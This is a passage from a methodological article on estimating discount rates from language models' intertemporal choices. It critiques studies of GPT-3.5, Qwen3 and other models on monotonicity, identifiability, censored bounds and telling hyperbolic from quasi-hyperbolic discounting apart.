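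The regressions that Goli and Singh ran to compare languages give a hint of something like this. A regression that gave each of the nine delays its own average explained 5.0% of the variance in the answers, and one that gave each of the 63 combinations of delay and rate its own average explained 5.9%. The additional 0.9 percentage points are small, but they imply that, at the same delay, the share of answers choosing the later reward typically differed by about four percentage points from one rate to another. Sampling error alone would produce differences of about one point if the answers were independent. The amounts therefore probably affected GPT-3.5's choices, though they did not produce the steady rise in the later share that discounting requires. GPT-3.5 may have reacted to particular numbers, such as round ones, or its later share may have risen with the rate at some delays and fallen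 at others.

A better test looks at the offered rate within each delay. The simplest version compares the later shares at the lowest and highest rates, separately for every pair of dates. A fuller version fits a logistic regression, which models the log of the odds of choosing the later option. In Goli and Singh's choice model these log odds equal

(1/mu) × ln(r2/r1) + (1/mu) × ln(D(t2)/D(t1)).

The second term is the same for every question with the same dates, so a separate constant for each pair of dates absorbs it, whatever the discount function is. The coefficient on ln(r2/r1) must then be positive. The logarithm also keeps a single very large reward from dominating the result. Estimating the coefficient separately for each delay shows whether its sign differs between delays.

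With only 20 answers per question, as in the example grid, neighbouring rates will often appear out of order by chance, so the researcher should judge the trend over the whole column.

### Both rewards on the same date

In the same-date control described earlier, which checks whether a language model can compare the amounts, GPT-3.5 chose the larger reward 74% of the time. This share rose by a statistically significant 1.2 percentage points for every 1,000-token increase in the gap between the rewards.

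Goli and Singh found that GPT-3.5 usually took the larger reward when the dates were equal and the sooner one when they differed, regardless of the amounts. They call this a lexicographic preference, meaning that GPT-3.5 ranks rewards by date and considers the amount only if the dates are the same. They kept this description in the abstract when the journal Marketing Science published the work in *Frontiers* the following year (Goli and Singh, 2024).

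A strict lexicographic preference fits GPT-3.5's data poorly. A lexicographic chooser who puts time first would take the sooner option in every answer of the main experiment, but GPT-3.5 took the later one in 22% of them. Such a chooser would also give the same answers as an exponential discounter with a discount rate above 200% and almost no noise, because the interest rates offered stop at 200%. GPT-3.5's share of later choices stayed level as the offers improved, which is evidence against discounting, but a strict lexicographic preference does not explain those choices either.

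Goli and Singh concede that a standard lexicographic chooser is deterministic and would always pick the larger of two same-date rewards. They attribute departures from this to randomness in the answers, and define a lexicographic random utility function as one in which the amounts influence the choice only when the dates are equal.

This definition does not require a preference for the earlier payment. A chooser who tossed a coin whenever the dates differed would satisfy it, and so would one who always took the first option listed. The definition therefore restates the finding that amounts did not matter across dates, without explaining it. The finding itself rests on a slope too small to distinguish from zero, which does not show that the amounts had no influence.

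### Lapses as an alternative explanation

GPT-3.5 scored 74% on a question as easy as choosing between 1,000 and 7,376 tokens on the same day, which suggests that it often failed to use the information in the prompt. If it compared the rewards correctly in some answers and picked at random in the rest, about half of the random picks would be wrong. The 26% of answers that were wrong would then imply random picks in 52% of answers.

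The pattern of errors supports lapses over the usual random utility model, in which mistakes are common when two options are close in value and rare when they are far apart. With a mu of 1, that model predicts that a chooser would pick 1,041 tokens over 1,000 in 51% of answers, and 7,376 over 1,000 in 88%. Goli and Singh's fitted line for GPT-3.5 rises only from 71% to 79% over the same range, so errors were nearly as frequent when the amounts were furthest apart as when they were closest.

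Lapses could also reconcile the lexicographic reading with some of the results. If GPT-3.5 had picked at random in 52% of the main experiment's answers and taken the sooner option in all the others, it would have chosen the later reward 26% of the time, close to the actual 22%. The averages are therefore compatible with GPT-3.5 preferring earlier payment but acting on that preference only about half the time. But a chooser who ranks rewards by date alone has no reason to treat a wait of three years differently from a wait of one month, and GPT-3.5 chose the later reward at different rates depending on the length of the delay. The amounts may have had little effect because GPT-3.5 ranked dates above them or because it could not combine amount and date in a single judgement, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

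The order of the options may also have contributed. If GPT-3.5 always chose the sooner reward when it was listed first, and chose the later reward 44% of the time when that was listed first, the pooled share of later choices would again be 22%.

As a further control, the researcher could offer a choice between 1,250 tokens in one month and 1,000 tokens in thirteen months, so that the larger reward also comes sooner. Discounting and a lexicographic preference both favour the larger reward here, so choosing the smaller one is an error. The error rate would show how often the language model makes mistakes when the dates differ, which questions with equal dates cannot show. If errors were rare, the later choices in the main grid would need an explanation other than mistakes.

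### A different way of asking GPT-3.5

Another experiment from the same year suggests that the format of the question mattered. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-turbo 100 points to divide between a reward today and a reward one month later. The exchange rate between points and each reward changed from task to task, so the return to waiting varied. They ran 100 sets of 25 tasks, then measured how close the choices in each set came to maximising some utility function that increases with both rewards.

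GPT-3.5 scored highly, and above people who did the same tasks, but this does not show that it responded to the interest rate. The score measures whether the choices are consistent with one another. An extremely impatient chooser who put all 100 points on today's reward in every task would get a perfect score, because a utility function that places almost all its weight on today's reward accounts for those choices. So a language model could score highly even if it ignored amounts whenever dates differed.

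Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's scores fell significantly when they changed the format in either of two ways, in a study that also covered choices about risk, other people and food. One version stated prices as points per unit of reward instead of units per point, which left the available choices the same. The other replaced free division with a list of 11 options. That list is closer to Goli and Singh's format, in which GPT-3.5 had to pick one of two options, so the way Goli and Singh asked the question may explain part of the flat response. The cautious conclusion is that GPT-3.5 failed the monotonicity test in their format, which is enough to rule out fitting a discount function to those answers.

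### Open models in 2026

Some models newer than GPT-3.5 also fail in this way. Tak and colleagues tested five open models, whose weights anyone can download (two sizes of Qwen3, two sizes of Llama 3.1, and Olmo3-7B), and most lacked the pattern that discounting predicts. However, Fish and colleagues found that frontier models such as GPT-5 switch steeply from the sooner option to the later one as the interest rate rises.

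Tak and colleagues fitted one equation to each language model's answers:

P(later) = σ(b0 + b_d × delay + b_p × premium).

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. A discounter should have a positive b_p, because a larger premium makes waiting more attractive, and a negative b_d, because a longer delay makes waiting less attractive. So the premium needed to keep the later share at one half rises with the delay.

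For most of the language models, including several that reasoned before answering, the fitted equation did not have this shape. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception. It required larger premiums for longer delays both with and without reasoning, although the size of the premium differed between the two settings and discounting was weak over short delays. The smaller Qwen3-4B accepted less compensation for a longer wait.

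These results combine a test of the response to the amount with a test of the response to delay. The monotonicity test concerns only b_p, the response to the amount when the dates are fixed. If Qwen3-4B needed a smaller premium at longer delays, but chose the later reward more often as the premium grew, then it passed the monotonicity test and failed on b_d, the response to delay. GPT-3.5, in contrast, hardly responded to the amount. Qwen3-4B's choices would still conflict with all three discount functions, because under each of them a reward never gains value by arriving later. Reporting b_p and b_d separately shows which problem a language model has.

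The choice of questions also limits what the fitted equations can show. In one set, Tak and colleagues fixed the later amount at $25, $55 or $85, varied the sooner amount, and assigned delays from 7 to 180 days in rotation, so each pair of amounts appeared with only one delay. The other set crossed seven pairs of amounts with six pairs of dates, which allows comparisons with the dates held fixed. But its least generous offer for waiting was $6 today or $7 in 42 days, a yearly rate of about 280%. A chooser with a break-even rate of 10% or 100% should choose the later amount every time, so we could not learn from its answers how it responds to the premium. Some of the missing structure may therefore reflect a shortage of offers near the point where a language model would switch.

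Tak and colleagues print one reasoning trace in which a language model calculates an interest rate but doesn't use it to choose. In a separate test of consistency, they offered Qwen3-8B $105 tomorrow or $100 today, with "Indifferent" as a third possible answer. The model correctly calculated a return of 5% a day, compared this with a realistic daily rate of 0.05%, and noted that waiting was better at the realistic rate. It then went back and forth over the lack of a stated interest rate in the question, and answered "Indifferent". Qwen3-8B had the clearest discounting pattern of the language models in the study. The trace shows that a wrong answer need not come from poor arithmetic, though a single trace cannot show how common the problem is.

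A larger model in the same family gives a less clear result. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* offered Qwen3-32B, with reasoning switched off, a choice between a sooner reward and a later one at eight ratios, with the later reward 1 to 100 times the sooner one. Each ratio was tested at 12 delays, from an hour to ten years, and with eight different sums of money. Without any intervention, Qwen3-32B chose the later reward in 54.7% of answers. At some delays, it chose the later reward less often when the ratio rose. However, the share of later choices at each ratio and delay is based on only eight answers, one per sum, so a single changed answer moves it by 12.5 percentage points. Isolated reversals are therefore not strong evidence against monotonicity.

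They still matter for how a researcher summarises the data. The paper averages the choices across all eight ratios at each delay and converts the average into the ratio at which Qwen3-32B would be indifferent. This calculation returns a number for any set of answers, so a language model that picked at random would receive an indifference ratio of 10, as if it required ten times the money to wait. Only the separate shares for each ratio can show whether the language model was responding to the offers.

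## Why a discount rate cannot be estimated when choices ignore the interest rate

A fitting program will return a discount rate even for answers that fail the monotonicity test. To see why the number is worthless, take the noisy exponential model from the earlier sections and a delay of one year. The log-odds of the later option are then

[ln(1 + i) − ln(1 + delta)] / mu,

where i is the offered interest rate. Plotted against ln(1 + i), this is a straight line with a slope of 1/mu and an intercept of −ln(1 + delta)/mu. The later share is one half where the line crosses zero, which happens when i equals delta. The discount rate therefore comes from a division:

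ln(1 + delta) = −intercept / slope.

If choices ignore the interest rate, the slope is zero and the line never crosses. Buchanan and Foster's measure of attitudes to risk is also a ratio of two slopes, and they state the same condition: choices identify the measure only if the slope in the denominator is not zero. Changing the temperature from question to question does not help, because it rescales both slopes together. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) describes the standard experiment, which measures time preference by how choices respond when future values vary and current payoffs stay fixed. If choices do not respond, the experiment provides no information about time preference.

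### A flat later share of 22%

Suppose a language model picks the later option in exactly 22 of 100 answers at each of Goli and Singh's seven offered rates, from 5% to 200%, with a delay of one year. (GPT-3.5's average was also 22%.) The log-odds are ln(0.22/0.78), or −1.27, at every rate. For any large mu, the best-fitting delta then satisfies

ln(1 + delta) ≈ 0.45 + 1.27 × mu,

where 0.45 is the average of ln(1 + i) over the seven rates. A larger mu flattens the curve, and a larger delta brings it back down to 22%.

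| mu | Best-fitting discount rate, per year | Predicted later share at 5% | Predicted later share at 200% | Loss of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470% | 15% | 34% | 7.3 |
| 2 | 1,900% | 19% | 28% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 88,000% | 21% | 24% | 0.3 |
| 10 | 49,000,000% | 21% | 23% | 0.1 |

The last column shows how far the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed answers) falls below that of a perfectly flat curve. A value of mu can be rejected at the usual 95% level only if this shortfall is more than about 1.9, which rules out a mu of 1 but not 2, 5 or 10. Raising mu from 5 to 10 multiplies delta by more than 500 but changes the log-likelihood by only 0.2.

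In a plot of the likelihood over mu and delta, these combinations form a ridge that keeps rising very slightly forever. The answers require ln(1 + delta)/mu to be close to 1.27, which sets the direction of the ridge, but they don't determine a position along it. *On near-redundancy and identifiability of parametric hazard regression models under censoring* (2023) treats flat or nearly flat ridges as the sign that data cannot determine a parameter in practice. It recommends checking with a profile likelihood, which means fixing the parameter at a series of values, refitting everything else each time, and seeing whether the fit gets worse. In this example the fit becomes unacceptable when delta falls below about 1,720% a year, but it never gets worse as delta rises.

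### Why software still prints a number

A fitting program climbs the ridge until a step improves the fit too little to continue, or until it reaches a limit the programmer set. The discount rate it outputs therefore depends on where it stopped.

Real samples are rarely exactly flat, which makes the problem harder to notice. With 700 answers like these, the standard error of the slope is about 0.26. If the slope is one standard error above zero by chance, the estimated discount rate is about 19,000 per cent, and if it is half a standard error above zero, the estimate is 2.2 million per cent. In about half of all samples the slope is below zero. An infinite mu then fits better than any positive finite value, so the program again moves along the ridge towards larger values of mu.

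The printed standard error may also fail to show that the discount rate cannot be estimated. Programs often calculate it from the curvature of the likelihood at the point where they stopped. *On structural and practical identifiability* (2021) shows that intervals based on curvature can be finite even when the data do not limit the parameter.

A rate of 88,000% looks wrong, but a flat share of one half can produce a believable estimate. The log-odds are zero, so the term with mu disappears from the formula above, leaving ln(1 + delta) ≈ 0.45 and a discount rate of 56%. A language model that chose between the two options at random could therefore appear to have a moderately high discount rate. The 56% is just an average of the rates the researcher offered. If those rates were spread evenly between 1% and 20%, the same random choices would give an estimate of about 10%.

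An order effect can be mistaken for a preference in the same way. Tak and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of Olmo3-7B chose between bets largely by the order in which they appeared, which made it seem neutral between known and unknown odds.

### A confidence interval without an upper limit

Fieller's problem is the difficulty of putting a confidence interval around a ratio. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007) explains the solution that Fieller published in 1940. One of its examples is finding where a fitted line reaches a chosen height, which is how the break-even rate is found. Fieller's method tests whether each candidate value is compatible with the data, and the confidence set contains every value that passes.

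If the slope differs significantly from zero, the confidence set is a finite interval. Otherwise the set is unbounded and contains either every value or every value outside a finite interval.

For the flat share of 22%, Fieller's method rejects discount rates between −86% and about 1,650% and keeps all the others. Rates below −86% belong to curves on which the later share falls as the offer improves, so a positive mu rules them out and leaves every rate above about 1,650%, with no upper limit. The profile likelihood put the lower limit at 1,720% because it uses a slightly different approximation. For the coin-tosser, Fieller's method rejects no discount rate.

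Choosing another method does not solve the problem. Franz cites proofs that any method that always gives a finite interval for a ratio can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large margin. The ordinary bootstrap, which re-estimates the ratio on many resampled copies of the data, is such a method. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) finds that in large samples the percentile bootstrap behaves just like the delta method, the standard approximation that can fail when the denominator is close to zero.

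Publishing only the finite intervals does not avoid the problem either. Franz points out that the true confidence level of the intervals left after this selection can be arbitrarily low. A comparison of twenty language models should therefore include those without a finite interval in its results table, marked as such.

### Testing the limiting case on other delays

The lower limit of 1,650% could still be a finding if the language model is both extremely impatient and extremely noisy. Choices at other delays can test this, because the log-odds in the noisy exponential model are proportional to the delay. As mu grows, the log-odds approach −1.27 times the delay in years, whatever the offered rate.

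| Delay | Later share in the limiting case |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 47% |
| 6 months | 35% |
| 1 year | 22% |
| 2 years | 7% |
| 3 years | 2% |

In the limiting case, the chooser ignores the interest rate but is very sensitive to the length of the wait. Over one month, the reward loses so little value relative to the noise that the chooser picks the two options almost equally often. A language model that also picked the later option 22% of the time at one month would not fit this case.

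GPT-3.5 does not fit the limiting case either. Its share of choices for the later reward works out to about 30% for delays of one to six months and 12% for delays of a year or more, based on figures in *Language, Time Preferences, and Consumer Behavior* (Goli and Singh, 2023), an early version of their study. If the limiting case matched the 30%, the share would fall from 43% at one month to about 16% at six months, and would average about 1% for the longer delays. GPT-3.5's share typically differed by only about two percentage points among the delays of up to six months.

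In the early version, Goli and Singh took the drop at one year as evidence against exponential discounting, because an exponential chooser should pick the later reward equally often at every delay. That test is too strict for a noisy exponential chooser, which should pick the later reward less often as the delay grows if its discount rate is above the rates offered. The stronger evidence against exponential discounting is that the shape of the fall doesn't match what a noisy exponential chooser would produce. In the later version, Goli and Singh conclude that GPT-3.5's answers are unsuitable for estimating a discount rate.

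### Always sooner and always later

A language model that always takes the sooner option, or always the later one, also has a flat later share, but its answers still put a bound on its discount rate. If it refuses every offer from 5% to 200%, its discount rate could be anything above 200%. If it accepts every offer, the rate could be anything below 5%, including zero. These answers are censored, because the interest rate at which the model would switch lies outside the range of the questions.

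*Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology* (2012) shows the profile likelihood in such a case. The curve falls on one side and flattens out on the other, so the confidence interval has only one limit. For the model that always takes the sooner option, the curve is flat for discount rates above 200%, because they all fit the answers equally well once mu is small enough.

The flat share of 22% also produced a one-sided limit, but its 1,650% comes from extending a curve far beyond any offer, with a slope that the data did not show to exist. The 200% limit from the censored answers comes from an offer that the language model refused. The censored answers also fit the discounted utility model better as the noise shrinks, while the flat share fits best when the noise is infinite and value has no influence on choice.

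When answers are censored, the researcher can widen the range of interest rates. If a language model refuses to wait for 200% interest, the researcher can offer 400% and 1,000%, and if it accepts 5%, 2% and 0.5%. An ordinary discounter will eventually switch, but a model that ranks rewards by date alone will keep refusing, so each higher offer will only raise the lower bound on its discount rate. The bound will still describe the choices correctly, but each increase makes it less plausible as a measure of discounting.

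A bound is more certain when there are more answers at the most extreme offer. If all 20 independent answers there are for the sooner option, the true later share is below 14% with 95% confidence. With only five answers, it could be as high as 45%. The bound also varies with the delay in grids such as Fish and colleagues', where the highest rate offered differs between delays. A few stray answers need not invalidate a bound. A later share of 2% at every rate is flat and above zero, but if the language model makes mistakes about as often on questions with an obvious answer, the researcher can treat it as always choosing the sooner option.

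### Answers stuck at the highest offer

A bound can easily be mistaken for an estimate, as a study of waiting time shows. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five language models to act as a user's assistant and decide whether the user should accept money for waiting an extra hour for an appointment. The prompts placed the user in one of 193 countries and offered 49 amounts from $1 to $25. For each country, the study fitted a logistic curve and took the amount at which the answer changed from no to yes as the price of the wait. This price is not a discount rate, but both are estimated from the point at which the choice switches.

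When the fitted crossing lay above $25, He and colleagues recorded it as $25. They also tested three wordings of the same offer. Mistral-Large-3's average price ranged from $9 to $18 across the continents under two of the wordings, but its price was at the $25 cap for all 193 countries under the third.

Those 193 values show only that Mistral-Large-3 had not switched by $25 in any country. It might have switched at $26 in one country and $200 in another, or refused at any price, so the values are not evidence that it values an hour equally in Switzerland and Afghanistan. The cap also affects the averages. For Africa, the average over the three wordings is $16.50, which counts the third wording as $25 and implies an average of about $12.25 for the two wordings with estimates. Since the third price is at least $25, the true average is at least $16.50, with no upper limit.

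He and colleagues excluded the capped values when comparing Mistral-Large-3's prices with national income, and they list the cap among the study's limitations. They chose the cap after a pilot in ten countries with offers of $20, $30 and $40. Four of the five language models in the pilot mostly accepted at $20, and acceptance peaked at $30. Claude-Haiku-4.5 did not mostly accept at $20, but it also accepted no more often at $40 than at $30. They concluded that higher offers would add little.

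If Claude-Haiku-4.5's acceptance rate in the pilot stays below one half and does not rise between $30 and $40, its answers may not depend on the amount offered, and acceptance might never reach one half even over a wider range. A few much higher offers, such as $100 and $500, would help to distinguish this case from censoring, where acceptance would reach one half at an amount above the range tested.

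An earlier study from the same group, *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov et al., 2025), reported some prices as bounds but then averaged them as if they were exact. It offered language models between €0.10 and €1,000 to accept an hour's wait, a 5 km walk, an hour of hunger or a painful shock. Mixtral 8x22B refused every offer for the shock and accepted every offer for the hunger, so the table lists its prices as "more than €1,000" and "less than €0.10". The average of its four prices, €252.72, counts these as exactly €1,000 and €0.10. If the top offer had been €10,000 and Mixtral had still refused every offer for the shock, the average would have been about €2,500. The study also ranked the models on each task, which is usually possible even when a price is known only as a bound. By average rank, Mixtral came fourth of six, counting from the lowest price, although its average price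 was the highest.

Tak and colleagues faced the same problem when they used a prompt to make Qwen3-4B fearful. The model then rejected every coin-flip gamble, so they could not calculate its loss aversion, which is also a ratio of two coefficients. For their chart, they drew a stand-in line at 2.94, which is 5% above the largest gain-to-loss ratio offered ($14 to $5). They say the line is for visualisation. Its position depends on the range of gambles offered, so it is not an estimate of the model's loss aversion.

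Before accepting a bound, a researcher should also check the model's choices on the offers next to the most extreme one. Cedro and colleagues found that some language models tended to reject rewards of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 while accepting nearby amounts. A model that refuses the largest offer when it is a round number may therefore be reacting to the number itself.

### Pooling prompts or languages

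Combining answers from different prompts can create a flat curve that no single prompt produced. Suppose a language model always takes the later option under 22% of the prompts and always takes the sooner option under the rest. The pooled later share is then 22% at every interest rate, as in the worked example. Analyzed separately, the answers would show a discount rate below 5% for the first group of prompts and above 200% for the second. Pooling them gives a ridge instead, and perhaps a printed discount rate of 88,000%.

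Pooling can also produce a plausible estimate that doesn't match the model's choices in any condition. If a language model switches sharply to the later reward at an interest rate of 10% in one language and 100% in another, the pooled data show it choosing the later reward half the time at every rate in between. A curve fitted to these data might cross one half at around 48%, with a gradual slope that suggests noisy choices, although the choices in each language contained hardly any noise.

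Cedro and colleagues found that the lowest payment for which Llama 3.3 70B chose to wait an hour was about €1 when the prompt was in English and €6 when it was in French. In Chinese, the model chose not to wait even for €1,000. The average over eleven versions of the prompt was €92, which was not close to the amount for any single version.

Researchers should therefore plot and fit each prompt and language separately before combining them. Averaging the separate estimates can be unreliable if some slopes are weak. In the extreme case Franz describes, the numerator and denominator of each ratio both vary around zero, and the average of many such ratios is no more precise than a single one. Adding more languages would not help in that case.

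### What each pattern permits

The following rule applies to one pair of dates, one prompt and one language at a time.

| Later share as the offered rate rises | What the researcher can report |
|---|---|
| Rises clearly and crosses one half within the range | A break-even rate with a confidence interval |
| Rises clearly but stays below one half | A lower bound at the highest rate offered |
| Rises clearly but starts above one half | An upper bound at the lowest rate offered |
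| Stays at or very near zero | A lower bound at the highest rate offered |
| Stays at or very near one | An upper bound at the lowest rate offered |
| Stays level at some other value | No rate and no bound |
| Falls, or crosses one half repeatedly by more than chance | No rate and no bound |

"Rises clearly" means that the slope is significantly above zero, which is also the condition for Fieller's method to give a finite interval. In the second and third rows, the researcher could extend the fitted line to estimate where it crosses one half. That estimate assumes the line stays straight beyond the range of offers tested, so testing a few offers outside that range would give better evidence.

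Exponential discounting uses the same discount rate for all delays, so a break-even rate or bound for one pair of dates applies to that rate. Different delays may produce different rows of the table, such as a lower bound of 80% at one month and an estimate of 30% at one year. No single exponential discount rate fits both results, even though one of them is only a bound.

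## Varying the delay to separate exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting

A break-even rate that falls as the delay grows rules out exponential discounting with linear value. Hyperbolic discounting, quasi-hyperbolic discounting and inattention to dates can all produce this pattern, so a researcher has to vary both the delay and the front-end delay before it to tell them apart.

### How the break-even rate changes with the delay

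Let f be the front-end delay and T the delay, both in years. At the break-even rate i, the growth of the reward over the delay exactly makes up for its loss of weight, so

(1 + i)^T = D(f) / D(f + T),

where D is the discount function. The right-hand side depends on the function:

- Under exponential discounting it is (1 + delta)^T, so i equals delta at every delay.
- Under hyperbolic discounting it is 1 + kT/(1 + kf).
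- Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting it is (1 + delta)^T / beta if the sooner reward is immediate, and (1 + delta)^T if it is not.

The table gives the break-even rates for an exponential chooser with a delta of 10%, a hyperbolic chooser with a k of 1 per year, and a quasi-hyperbolic chooser with a beta of 0.9 and a delta of 10%.

| Chooser | Front-end delay | Delay of 1 month | Delay of 1 year | Delay of 3 years |
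|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | any | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Hyperbolic | none | 161% | 100% | 59% |
| Hyperbolic | 1 month | 143% | 92% | 56% |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | none | 289% | 22% | 14% |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 month or more | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The quasi-hyperbolic chooser's yearly rate of 289% comes from needing only 120 extra tokens to give up 1,000 today and wait a month. About 111 of those tokens make up for the payment no longer being immediate, and only 9 for the month of waiting. The 111 tokens are the same at any delay, so they raise the yearly rate a lot over one month but only a little over three years. Over one week this chooser needs 1,113 tokens, or about 26,000% a year. The hyperbolic chooser needs 1,019 tokens over one week, or 169% a year, and its break-even rate never exceeds 172% however short the delay.

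Very short delays therefore separate hyperbolic from quasi-hyperbolic discounting well, while long ones may not separate them at all. A quasi-hyperbolic chooser with a beta of 0.71 and a delta equivalent to a 41% annual discount rate has break-even annual rates of 100% over one year and 59% over three, the same as the hyperbolic chooser in the table. Over one month, its break-even annual rate is about 9,000%, compared with 161% for the hyperbolic chooser.

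Unfortunately, the break-even rate is hardest to measure at short delays. In the noisy exponential model, the log-odds of choosing the later option rise with ln(1 + i) at a slope of T/mu, which is one-twelfth as steep at one month as at one year. A researcher would need roughly 144 times as many answers near the break-even rate to estimate it as precisely at one month as at one year.

Reward size can also make the break-even rate fall as the delay grows, even if a chooser's discounting is otherwise exponential. At any given offered rate, a longer delay means a larger later amount, so the rate will fall if the chooser discounts large sums at lower rates.

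When the sooner reward is immediate, the premium that a hyperbolic chooser requires is kT, a straight line in the delay T, whereas the premium that an exponential chooser requires curves upwards. Tak and colleagues fitted an equation that makes the required premium a straight line in the delay whatever the answers are. Qwen3-8B's fitted line rises, which is evidence that the model required more for longer waits, but not that it discounted hyperbolically rather than exponentially.

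### What the front-end delay adds

Goli and Singh's design always postpones the sooner reward by a month. As the table shows, such a design cannot distinguish quasi-hyperbolic from exponential discounting, no matter how many delays it includes. It can still detect hyperbolic discounting, because the hyperbolic chooser's rate falls from 143% to 56% across the three delays.

In Fish and colleagues' design, the sooner payment is always immediate. Hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting then both predict that the break-even interest rate falls as the later payment is delayed further, so only the exact shape of the fall can separate them. Changing the front-end delay separates them more clearly, as the earlier example with payments a year apart showed, and the difference is larger with payments a month apart. As the front-end delay goes from zero to one month to one year, the hyperbolic chooser's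 break-even annual rate falls from 161% to 143% to 63%, while the quasi-hyperbolic chooser's falls from 289% to 10% and stays there.

Few studies of people vary both delays widely, which Cheung attributes to differences in how psychologists and economists run experiments. Psychologists mostly ask hypothetical questions with an immediate sooner reward and delays of up to 25 years. Economists pay their participants, which in practice limits delays to about a year, and they focus on comparing immediate with postponed sooner rewards. As a result, few studies can compare the psychologists' hyperbolic model with the economists' quasi-hyperbolic one. Experiments on language models involve no payments, so researchers can combine long delays with several front-end delays.

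Researchers also have to decide what counts as immediate. Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) point out in *Four days later in Cincinnati* that the quasi-hyperbolic model does not specify how long the present lasts. If a language model treats "tomorrow" like "today", its break-even rate will stay high at a front-end delay of one day and drop at some longer delay. Adding front-end delays of a day and a week would locate the drop.

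### The preference-reversal test

The simplest test using a front-end delay has two questions. In the first, the researcher offers a smaller reward now or a larger one later. In the second, the researcher postpones both rewards by the same amount of time. Choosing the smaller reward in the first question and the larger one in the second is a preference reversal, which violates stationarity.

This test also works when answers are noisy. An exponential chooser's log-odds depend on the delay but not on the front-end delay, so its later share should be the same in both questions for any discount rate and any mu. A difference larger than sampling error is evidence against exponential discounting, and the researcher doesn't have to estimate a rate first.

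Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma (1995) asked people to choose between 100 guilders and 110 guilders four weeks later, a return of about 245% a year for waiting. Read and colleagues report that 82% of respondents took the 100 guilders when it was available immediately, but only 37% did so when it was 26 weeks away.

To produce a reversal, the offer must be one that the chooser would refuse when the sooner payment is immediate but accept when both payments are delayed. At 100% a year over one month, the quasi-hyperbolic chooser from the table reverses as soon as the sooner payment is no longer immediate, and the hyperbolic chooser reverses once the front-end delay passes about five months. At 5%, neither reverses because both always take the sooner reward. A chooser that never reverses may therefore not be an exponential discounter.

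*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) gave this test to 20 language models, all since replaced by newer ones. The test was one of 30 for cognitive bias, each with 1,000 versions set in 200 management scenarios. The models could reason freely before answering on a seven-point scale. A positive score meant that a model shifted towards the larger reward when both rewards were distant, and answering at random gave a score of zero.

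| Language model | Hyperbolic discounting score |
|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.39 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.03 |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 0.02 |

The average score suggests that many of these language models became more patient when both rewards were distant, but it does not show what share of answers reversed. For most of their tests, Malberg and colleagues calculate the score as the difference between the two answers divided by the larger answer. With that formula, a shift from a strong to a weak preference for the sooner reward would raise the score without any reversal. GPT-4o mini's low score is also hard to interpret, because a language model that takes the larger reward in both questions scores zero.

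The test cannot separate hyperbolic from quasi-hyperbolic choosers, although it is named after hyperbolic discounting. One question offers an immediate reward and the other delays both rewards by a long time. Both kinds of chooser can take the sooner reward in the first question and the later reward in the second. A high score also doesn't show that a language model discounts at all. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.39, but its choices hardly responded to the interest rate in Goli and Singh's experiment. A language model that favours any option described as immediate would also score highly.

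Read and colleagues describe other reasons a preference might reverse. Someone who thinks that one in ten promised payments never arrives will value every delayed reward 10% less, as a beta of 0.9 does. A boy offered $100 today may want it in time for his girlfriend's birthday in three weeks, but have no reason to prefer $100 in 26 weeks to $110 in 30. The business settings in Malberg and colleagues' questions could supply such reasons, for example a budget that expires, and questions that mention only tokens are less likely to do so.

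A language model may also reproduce what it has learned about people. In a transcript printed by Mazyaki and colleagues, a language model explained when it would switch from money in one week to money in four weeks. It wrote that its answer reflected a common human pattern, "hyperbolic discounting". But all the questions it had been given used the same two dates, so its answers could not have shown whether its discounting was hyperbolic or exponential. Since the coffee and apple examples of preference reversal are common in the literature, a researcher should use unfamiliar amounts and dates.

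### Should the later share stay constant across delays?

Comparing later shares across delays may seem simpler than finding break-even rates. Goli and Singh (2023) used this test in an early version of *Exploring the Influence of Language on Time-Reward Perceptions in Large Language Models*. They argued that a chooser's later share should be the same at every delay, whether the chooser discounts exponentially or hyperbolically.

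GPT-3.5 chose the later reward less often at a delay of one year, as the previous section described. The share of later choices fell from 31.0% to 13.6% in the ten languages that can leave the future unmarked, such as German, and from 28.5% to 10.3% in the other twelve.

Of the exponential and hyperbolic choosers the prediction was meant to cover, it holds in general only for an exponential chooser without noise. If delta is 60%, such a chooser accepts the offers of 75%, 100% and 200% and refuses the other four at every delay, so its later share stays at three sevenths. A noiseless quasi-hyperbolic chooser behaves the same way in this grid because the sooner reward is never immediate.

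A hyperbolic chooser should accept more offers at long delays, because its break-even annual rate falls as the delay between the rewards grows. With a k of 1 per year and the sooner reward a month away, its break-even rate is 143% a year for a one-month delay, so it accepts only the 200% offer. For a three-year delay the rate is 56%, and it accepts three of the seven offers.

Noise can push the share in the other direction. In the noisy exponential model, the odds of the later option are

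((1 + i)/(1 + delta))^(T/mu).

When the offered rate is below the discount rate, each extra year of delay multiplies the odds of choosing the later reward by the same fraction, so the share of later choices falls, as in the previous section's limiting case. The table shows this for a delta of 100% and a mu of 0.5.

| Chooser | Delay of 1 month | Delay of 1 year | Delay of 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
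| Exponential, no noise, delta 60%, all seven rates | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Hyperbolic, no noise, k = 1, all seven rates | 14% | 29% | 43% |
| Exponential with noise, offered 50% | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Exponential with noise, all seven rates | 49% | 39% | 28% |

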